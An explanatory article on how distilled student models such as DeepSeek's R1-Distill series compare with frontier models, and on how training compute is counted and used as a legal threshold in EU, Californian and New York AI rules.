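# Distilled small models near the frontier, and what they show about training compute as a measure of capability

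## Compute thresholds and how a student model learns from a teacher

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and took far more computation to train. Developers distil because a small model is faster and cheaper to run, and some students score close to models many times their size. The European Union and two American states decide which AI models need extra scrutiny largely by how much computation their training took, but a good student may have needed relatively little computation of its own.

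In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from Alibaba's Qwen family and fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had generated with its own much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the resulting student model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school pupils, on a single attempt. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released as its flagship in May 2024, solved 9.3%. The comparison favors the student because it learned from its teacher to reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o answers briefly. Even so, the size of the fine-tuning run would not have led a regulator to expect this result.

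### Why lawmakers count compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a single Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, roughly a thousand such chips would take a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

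Heim and Koessler's defense of compute as a legal yardstick starts from scaling laws. A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that loss falls smoothly as compute rises, roughly following a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the remaining loss that training can remove. Lower loss tends to come with better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage, through misuse or through its own failures, partly because more people come to rely on it.

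Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that all three correlations are loose. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it recovers, some abilities appear to emerge suddenly, and the harm a capable model can do depends on who wants to misuse it and how well institutions cope. They conclude that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

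Compute is still useful as a threshold, mainly because it can be known early and checked by outsiders. A developer can calculate a run's compute from the planned architecture and the amount of data before training begins, so a duty to guard the model against theft can apply while training is under way. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the data or the design. A capability test has to wait until there is a model to test, and a developer could hold down the score on one benchmark without giving up much real ability. Compute also tracks spending. At the paper's own (optimistic) rental price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at these levels leave most universities and small firms out of scope.

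The European Commission makes a similar argument in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which is that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. In the same passage, the Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and in a footnote it leaves open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

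Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve as an initial filter, not to settle what a developer must finally do about a model. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to test it for dangerous capabilities and notify the regulator, and the test results should then determine the precautions. It is acceptable for the filter to catch some harmless models. Missing a dangerous one is worse, because then nobody is required to test it.

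Distillation most directly challenges another of their claims, that compute is difficult to dodge. They argue that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold also cuts capability, and so gains nothing. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. Distillation does not fit either case well, because the student's developer changes what the student learns from, and the saving can come all at once, as soon as a strong enough teacher exists. A defender of thresholds can answer that the teacher's own training run may have exceeded the threshold, in which case the rules already covered the source of the capability. The strength of that answer depends on whether the same company developed both models and whether both developers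 come under the same law.

Other changes in training have also weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined this in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its AI Act, they write, pre-training (the long first run over a large body of text) made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Since then developers have added training in step-by-step reasoning, which seems to yield far more capability per FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scores 48% and o1-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, scores 77%, for extra training that probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Some of this is guesswork, because OpenAI has not said that o1 was built from GPT-4o or how much compute it took. o1 also uses more computation on each answer. A student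 that imitates a reasoning model picks up a gain that took little compute to begin with, so its score alone doesn't show how much compute was saved by imitation and how much by reasoning training.

Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the largest budgets. It thinks compute thresholds may still help identify which models deserve a closer look, provided that regulators keep checking whether the measure covers what drives capability.

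### The thresholds in late 2026

Two EU thresholds and one Californian threshold apply today, and New York's follows at the start of 2027.

- 10^23 FLOP in the EU. Above this amount, a model that can generate language, or make images or video from text, ordinarily counts as a general-purpose AI model, as the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirms. Its provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers escape the documentation duty under certain conditions.
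- 10^25 FLOP in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of that article as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model above this amount carries a presumption of "high impact capabilities", and with it the label of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.
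- 10^26 operations in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the definition: a "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than this amount to train. A developer that reaches the threshold must publish a short transparency report for each model it releases, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.
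- 10^26 operations in New York. The RAISE Act copies California's number and revenue line. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the duties, which include a transparency report for each new frontier model and a report to a state office within 72 hours of a critical safety incident. It also moves the start date to 1 January 2027, so the act is on the books but not yet in force.

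An American federal threshold came before all of these. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, share the results of their safety tests and report how they protected the model's weights. The order has since been revoked and matters now mainly as the source of the two states' threshold.

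These thresholds differ in legal force. The 10^23 figure comes from non-binding guidelines, and the European Commission treats it as a rule of thumb with exceptions on both sides. For example, a system that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it competently does a wide range of tasks, though the Commission expects such cases to be exceptional. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, but it only creates a presumption. Under Article 51, a model below it can receive the same classification if an evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. A small but highly capable student model could therefore come under the EU's strictest rules with far less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, provided someone identified its capabilities.

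California and New York, by contrast, define a frontier model only by its compute, so a foundation model below the threshold falls outside the definition however well it performs. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim and Koessler argue that compute has these practical advantages, so a replacement based on capability tests would start at a disadvantage.

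### Two ways to learn from a teacher

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A student can learn from the tokens the teacher picked or from the full set of probabilities at each step.

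Take the written text first. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the answers. Write yₜ for the token that the teacher chose at step t, cₜ for everything before it (the prompt and the answer so far), and q for the student's probabilities. The loss for one answer is

loss on written outputs = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

The loss is small when the student gives high probability to each token that the teacher wrote. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula on text from other sources. DeepSeek trained its students this way and, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, deliberately left out a further stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that might have raised their scores.

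Matching probabilities means comparing the student with the teacher over the whole vocabulary at every step. With p for the teacher's probabilities and v running over all tokens, the usual loss is

loss on output probabilities = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | cₜ) log( p(v | cₜ) / q(v | cₜ) )

Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as their predictions differ more. The text can come from any source, because the teacher only has to score it. Developers often divide the logits by a number greater than one, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. This raises the small probabilities, so they count more in the loss. Many also mix in some of the ordinary next-token loss.

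A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows what the probabilities add. The sentence so far is "She poured the tea into a", and the models give these probabilities to the next word:

| | cup | mug | hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Suppose the teacher writes "cup". The loss on written outputs depends only on the student's probability for "cup", so it is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36, for both students, even though student B's probability for "hat" is five times its probability for "mug". The loss on output probabilities is 0 for student A and about 0.32 for student B.

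The two losses also correct student B differently. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. With the written word as the target (1 for "cup", 0 for the rest), the differences are +0.30 for "cup", −0.05 for "mug" and −0.25 for "hat", so the update lowers "mug" even though it was already too low. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, the differences are 0 for "cup", +0.20 for "mug" and −0.20 for "hat", so the update corrects only the two probabilities that were wrong.

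More text would eventually close the gap. If the teacher completed this sentence a hundred times, about 25 completions would use "mug" and about five would use "hat", and a student trained on all of them would move towards the right proportions. With unlimited samples, the two losses have the same minimum. But real vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, and nearly every context in a long piece of reasoning occurs only once, so the student gets only one sample from each distribution. A student therefore learns more per token of training text from the teacher's probabilities, which is one reason it might need less compute of its own.

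Written text has practical advantages that partly make up for this. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, which a paying customer can collect even if the model's inner workings are secret. The two models can also split words into tokens differently. Matching probabilities in the simple form above requires a shared vocabulary and access to the teacher's full output, which in practice mostly limits it to a company's own models and models with published weights. The 72.6% in the opening example came from training on written answers, so this poorer signal can still teach a student a great deal when each answer includes the reasoning that led to it.

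Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for training a student to match a teacher's probabilities, and calls training on generated text "synthetic data". DeepSeek calls its fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers distillation. A definition that covers both is more useful for questions about compute, because in either case the student benefits from the teacher's training run, which is not counted in the student's own training compute.

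### Three ways to add up the compute

The compute attributed to a distilled model depends on which of four quantities are counted: pre-training the base model that the student starts from (B), the distillation step (D), training the teacher (T), and running the teacher to produce training material (G).

- Last-step compute = D
- Student-only compute = B + D
- Whole-chain compute = B + D + T + G

For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, D covers the fine-tuning on 800,000 samples, and B covers Alibaba's pre-training of the Qwen model. T covers the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, and the later training that turned it into a reasoning model. G covers generating the samples, including any that DeepSeek threw away. When a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities instead, G is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text.

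Last-step compute produces the most striking claims because it excludes the compute used to train the base model. It is a good indication of how much compute the next developer would need, given that the base model and the teacher are already available, but a poor one of how much it took to create the capability. Whole-chain compute includes every step, but it counts all of the teacher's compute toward each student. DeepSeek trained six students on the same material, so adding up their whole-chain totals would count DeepSeek-R1's compute six times. The laws differ in how much of the chain they include.

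Student-only compute comes closest to what the scaling laws describe, the computation used to train one model's own parameters. It is also the figure a developer gets by counting its model's training in the usual way. How well does this figure predict what a distilled model can do?

The natural test is to compare a student with models trained without a teacher, using the same compute as the student's own training. If the student does no better, a threshold that counts only its own compute is fair. If it performs like models trained with ten times as much, then a student just under 10^25 FLOP has abilities comparable to those of models near 10^26, but the rule would leave it below the threshold. Such a gap would not prove that the teacher caused it, since cleaner data, longer answers or test questions in the training set can also raise a small model's score.

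## Counting the compute that went into a student

Comparing a student with models trained without a teacher requires a compute figure for each. Developers of open models often publish parameter and token counts without a total in FLOP, but readers can estimate the total from those counts.

1. List every training run that shaped the student's parameters: the base model's pre-training, any later training of that base, and the distillation step. For whole-chain compute, add the runs that produced the teacher.
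2. Find the parameters and tokens for each run. If the developer went through the data several times, multiply the tokens by the number of passes, or epochs.
3. Calculate FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, count only the active ones.
4. For text that the teacher merely generated or scored, use 2 in place of 6.
5. Add up the runs, and write beside each figure whether its inputs are published, inferred or assumed.

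In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that regulators require developers to submit an itemized report justifying each estimate and exclusion.

### Where the 6 comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by one input number and adds the result to a running sum. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

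Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, explains why this takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Each layer needs gradients (the rates at which the loss changes) with respect to its parameters, to update them, and with respect to its inputs, to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each set of gradients takes a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP and brings the total to 6.

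*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this approximation, which is still standard, to relate loss to compute. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, keeps the factor of 6 for language models and adds a term for attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones.

Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and a formula based only on parameters leaves this out. *CWM* accounts for it by adding 6 × text length × layer width × number of layers to the compute for each token. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model has 64 layers with a width of 5,120, so a text of about 5,400 tokens adds roughly 5% to the parameter-only count, and one of 32,768 tokens adds about a third.

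Developers also differ over which parameters to count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Qwen's model cards (the data sheets published with the weights) list 32.5 billion parameters for the 32B base model, or 31.0 billion without embeddings, a difference of about 5%. For the 7B model they list 7.61 billion and 6.53 billion, so the choice changes the result by 14%.

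There can be a larger gap between the arithmetic that training requires and the arithmetic that the chips perform. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one more forward pass, which raises the factor from 6 to 8. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends not counting this recomputation. Casper and colleagues would count all the arithmetic the hardware performs, because they expect developers to exploit any exemption.

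With ordinary text lengths and no recomputation, the simple formula should be within 10 or 20% of the true figure if the inputs are right. The inputs are usually less reliable than the formula.

### The 32-billion-parameter student, run by run

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the student that solved 72.6% of the competition problems. The supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature*, describes its fine-tuning data precisely. There are 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.31 billion tokens in all. DeepSeek trained on them for two to three epochs, so the student processed between 8.6 and 12.9 billion tokens:

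6 × 32.5 billion × 8.6 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

6 × 32.5 billion × 12.9 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Before DeepSeek published the average sample length, outsiders had to guess it. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* assumed about 8,000 tokens per sample, around 50% too high. A small uncertainty remains because DeepSeek presumably counted with its own tokenizer, and Qwen's would split the same text a little differently.

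For the base model, the missing input is the number of pre-training tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training corpus of the largest open Qwen2.5 model at 18 trillion. If Alibaba trained the 32B model on the whole corpus too, its pre-training took

6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

If it saw only 15 trillion tokens, the figure falls to 2.9 × 10^24.

The last step therefore accounts for between 0.05 and 0.07% of the student-only total. This share is more certain than either compute figure on its own. Both runs trained the same parameters, so the parameter count and the factor of 6 cancel, leaving the ratio of fine-tuning tokens to pre-training tokens.

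### The teacher, and an estimate that was too high

DeepSeek-R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 specialized blocks called experts, of which 8 process any given token, along with one that processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

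6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

So the student's base model took about as much compute to pre-train as the teacher's.

Training compute can be checked independently by multiplying the hours of chip time by 3,600 seconds, the chip's peak speed and its utilization (the fraction of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic). The result should match the formula. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for China. Epoch AI calculated that the two figures agree if utilization was about 23%, which is unremarkable for a model of this kind. Many people at the time suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs, but Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had needed so many hours.

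After pre-training, DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to train the model to handle longer texts. At the same compute per chip-hour as in pre-training, that comes to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into a reasoning model is harder to count, because the model has to generate its own training text. The first paper on R1 left out the size of each training step, so Epoch AI used the size from DeepSeek's earlier work, which was 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. It estimated 8,000 steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens from the paper's charts. It also raised the compute per token from 6 to 8 FLOP per active parameter, since V3's attention mechanism uses a lot of compute when the model generates text. The result was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI warned that the size of each step was the estimate's largest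 source of uncertainty.

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* has since reported that each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers rather than the 65,536 Epoch AI had assumed, and that training ran for 10,400 steps. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, the estimate drops to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is probably too low, because answers grew longer during training and DeepSeek eventually allowed up to 65,536 tokens for each.

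An estimate based on chip-hours falls in between. DeepSeek reports 147,000 H800 hours for all the work between V3-Base and R1, including an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero and the creation of fine-tuning data. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H800 and a utilization of 5 to 20% during reinforcement learning. On those assumptions, the total is between 0.3 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1 to 3% of V3's pre-training. If DeepSeek did this work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is about twice as high, the upper end would be about 6%, which still makes a fifth implausible.

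The essay that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff also cites the figure of a fifth, as evidence that a little reasoning training can add a great deal of capability. The correction strengthens that argument, because the same improvement took even less compute, but it barely changes the teacher's total. An assumption too high by a factor of 128 would have raised the total by only about 15%, because pre-training accounts for nearly all of it.

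Generating the students' training material also took little compute. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 chip-hours to create its fine-tuning data, which at the same utilization is 0.9 to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as the last step. This stage was larger for phi-4, a small Microsoft model that learned partly from text by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training.

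An itemized account of the 32B student then looks like this:

| Training run or other use of compute | FLOP | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | Published parameters; assumes the full 18 trillion tokens |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | Published parameters, tokens and epochs |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |
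| Extending V3-Base to longer texts | 1.5 × 10^23 | Published hours; assumes the pre-training rate of work |
| Turning V3-Base into R1 | 0.3–1.0 × 10^23 | Published hours; assumed utilization |
| Generating the fine-tuning data | 0.9–3.6 × 10^21 | Published hours; assumed utilization |

Training the student alone took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the teacher took about the same, so the whole chain took about 7 × 10^24. Only the student's final fine-tuning took little compute, about a thousandth of the teacher's entire training. Saying that the student got close to its teacher with a thousandth of the compute therefore leaves out most of the student's own training.

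### The other five students

DeepSeek used the same samples and the same range of epochs for all six students, so only the base models differ. The 14B student started from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The 1.5B and 7B students started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba had pre-trained further on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). The table counts 19 trillion tokens for each. That may be a little high, because Alibaba built its previous generation of math models from intermediate checkpoints, copies saved before general pre-training finished.

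The other two students started from Meta's Llama models. Epoch AI says Llama 3 70B and its later versions took around twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which for a 70B model corresponds to about 15 trillion tokens. The table assumes the same token count for the 8B model. Parameter counts are the round numbers in the models' names, except for the 7B and 32B Qwen models.

| Student | Base model's training tokens | Last-step compute (FLOP) | Student-only compute (FLOP) | Whole-chain compute (FLOP) |
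|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 19 trillion | 0.8–1.2 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-7B | 19 trillion | 3.9–5.9 × 10^20 | 8.7 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama-8B | 15 trillion | 4.1–6.2 × 10^20 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-14B | 18 trillion | 0.7–1.1 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-32B | 18 trillion | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama-70B | 15 trillion | 3.6–5.4 × 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |

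In every row, the last step is less than a thousandth of the student-only total. The teacher took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 1.5B model took about a twentieth of that, the 7B and 8B models between a fifth and a quarter, and the 14B model a little under half. The 32B model took about as much as the teacher, and the 70B model nearly twice as much. The smaller students are therefore the relevant cases for judging whether a model can be capable without much training compute of its own.

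The choice of measure also determines which side of a legal threshold a student falls on. All six students are far below the EU's 10^23 FLOP guideline for general-purpose models if only the last step is counted. By student-only compute, all six are above that guideline but below the 10^25 threshold. The whole-chain figure for the 70B student is so close to 10^25 that it could be on either side, given the uncertainty in Llama's training compute.

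Even the whole-chain figure is incomplete for the two math-based students. Alibaba used its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models to write part of the mathematical text for pre-training, so the students' base models had already learned from larger models before DeepSeek trained them. The table does not include the compute used to train those larger models or to generate their text.

DeepSeek needed little additional compute to produce the students. Alibaba and Meta had already trained the base models, and DeepSeek had already trained R1 for its own purposes. Fine-tuning all six students took about 0.7 to 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.3% of the compute used to pre-train V3-Base.

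### Errors that change the answer

Leaving out the base model causes the largest error, making the 32B student's compute look 1,400 to 2,100 times smaller than it was. This mistake is easy to make because developers who announce a student often report only their own work. Training between pre-training and distillation is just as easy to overlook. The 70B student, for example, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. That fine-tuning belongs in the student-only total, although it probably used little compute compared with Llama's pre-training.

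One principled argument for leaving the base model out comes from Casper and colleagues. They would exempt open models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others, because their training history is often impossible to trace and everyone else can use them too. But they would count the training of a teacher that the developer built itself. For the 32B student, their rule gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as student-only compute, although it counts DeepSeek's compute instead of Alibaba's. For the 1.5B student, it gives about twenty times the student-only figure. A compute total for a distilled model therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention was used. Epoch AI's widely cited estimates include pre-training and post-training but leave out the generation of synthetic data.

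People sometimes estimate the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model using its total number of parameters. For V3-Base this gives 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The error matters legally because it would move V3 from well below the EU's 10^25 threshold to well above it. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, but training compute depends on how many of them process each token.

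Dollar figures mislead in other ways. The widely repeated cost of V3, $5.576 million, is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost 50% more for the same compute. The amount of compute done in a chip-hour also varies. Turning V3-Base into R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3 but, by the estimate above, only about 1 to 3% as much compute, because chips are idle more of the time during reinforcement learning.

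Some inputs, such as answers written by people, cost money but use no compute, while others take a great deal of compute to produce but are free to the developer. In an extreme example, DeepSeek could download Qwen's weights, the result of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for free and then fine-tune the 32B student for something like $3,000 to $9,000, at $2 an hour and a utilization of 15 to 35%. Because a model's cost may not reflect the compute behind it, Casper and colleagues propose separate legal thresholds for each.

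The last error is circular counting, which is easy to do with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because each contributed to the other's training. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the reasoning data for V3's post-training came from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". DeepSeek then used the finished V3 to rewrite some of R1's early training examples and to judge answers, and it reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1. Someone who adds R1's compute to V3's, and V3's to R1's, will count the same pre-training run at least twice.

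Listing V3-Base and V3 separately avoids circularity in counting the compute behind V3 and R1. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base once and built an early R1-type model from it. That model supplied data for training the finished V3, which DeepSeek then used to help train the R1 it released. Each of these runs counts once toward the total.

Keeping the runs separate also helps with a dispute about V3's cost. Casper and colleagues cite V3 as a case of misleading accounting, because DeepSeek reported less than $6 million without including the R1 model that had served as a teacher. They conclude that the true cost was much greater. DeepSeek had not published R1's cost when they wrote, but later reported $294,000 for everything between V3-Base and R1. If the teacher cost about the same, including it would have raised V3's reported cost by only about 5%. Research and discarded experiments could add much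 more, since Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development.

Some of the compute in the chain will stay uncounted, however carefully one separates the runs. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3-Base's pre-training, but it found that some web pages in the corpus contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may have learned from those answers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute went into the models that wrote them. Whole-chain totals for recent models are therefore best read as lower bounds.

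## Students trained on a teacher's written answers: DeepSeek-R1-Distill

Fine-tuning used less than a thousandth of the compute that went into each of DeepSeek's six students, yet it made ordinary open models strong at competition mathematics. The improvement must come from the samples, from what the base models had already learned, or from both. DeepSeek described its samples in detail, and other groups have since achieved much of the same effect with about a thousand samples. This evidence helps distinguish between the explanations.

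### How DeepSeek made the 800,000 samples

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that about three quarters of the students' training material came from an unfinished version of R1, and the rest from the pipeline behind DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model. People usually credit the material to R1 itself. Producing it took five steps.

1. DeepSeek trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for correct final answers in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English.
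2. For several thousand prompts, DeepSeek sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. People checked the rewritten versions.
3. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples and ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
4. From this checkpoint it drew several answers to each of a large set of prompts and threw away the wrong ones, a procedure that researchers call rejection sampling. Where a simple rule could not judge an answer, V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 samples remained.
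5. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and software work, some of them from V3's own fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks V3 wrote out its reasoning before the answer, but a prompt like "hello" got a plain reply.

Mathematics makes up 49% of the samples and programming 26%. Answers in these subjects average roughly 6,100 and 7,400 tokens, compared with 1,400 for general tasks, so the two subjects supply 92% of the text. A student's mathematics and programming scores therefore measure its performance in the subjects it trained on most.

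DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the samples and, after a last round of reinforcement learning, released the result as R1. It also fine-tuned the six smaller models on the same samples. So the students learned from an earlier checkpoint than the R1 whose scores usually appear beside theirs, though the two performed similarly. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest tasks, the earlier checkpoint solved 30.4% and the finished R1 solved 34.4%.

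DeepSeek trained the students only by fine-tuning them on these samples. It used texts of up to 32,768 tokens and generally set lower learning rates for larger models. It left out reinforcement learning to show what distillation could do alone.

### Scores at release in January 2025

DeepSeek released the students in January 2025 with the scores below. The GPT-4o version is from May 2024 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version is from October 2024. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 represents the frontier at the time. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

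| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |
| Student, Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student, Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student, Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student, Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
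| Student, Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| o1 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 | 2061 |

MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, many easier than AIME problems. Codeforces is a programming-contest site whose ratings work like chess ratings. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each and averaged the results.

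The improvement is uneven. The smallest student triples GPT-4o's score on AIME, but it scores 16 points lower than GPT-4o on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and solves about half as many LiveCodeBench problems. The students with 14 billion or more parameters beat GPT-4o in every column. Only the 70B student matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond.

Some of the students' advantage comes from writing long answers, but GPT-4o gains little from extra attempts. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The 7B student's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, which is higher than R1's score for a single answer.

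The 32B student scored 6.6 points below o1 on AIME and 6.2 below on LiveCodeBench, but 13.6 below on GPQA Diamond, so whether it was near the frontier in January 2025 depends on the test.

Student-only compute is a poor guide to AIME scores across model families. The 70B Llama student took about four times as much compute as the 14B Qwen student, but they scored 70.0% and 69.7% on AIME, respectively. The Llama student does better on GPQA Diamond. Both learned from the same samples, so the base models must differ in some way that parameters and FLOP do not capture. Alibaba's emphasis on mathematical text in pre-training Qwen is a likely reason.

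### The same base model without a teacher

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B model could have learned to reason on its own. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, without any examples from a teacher. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, so the model trained on over 5 million of its own answers.

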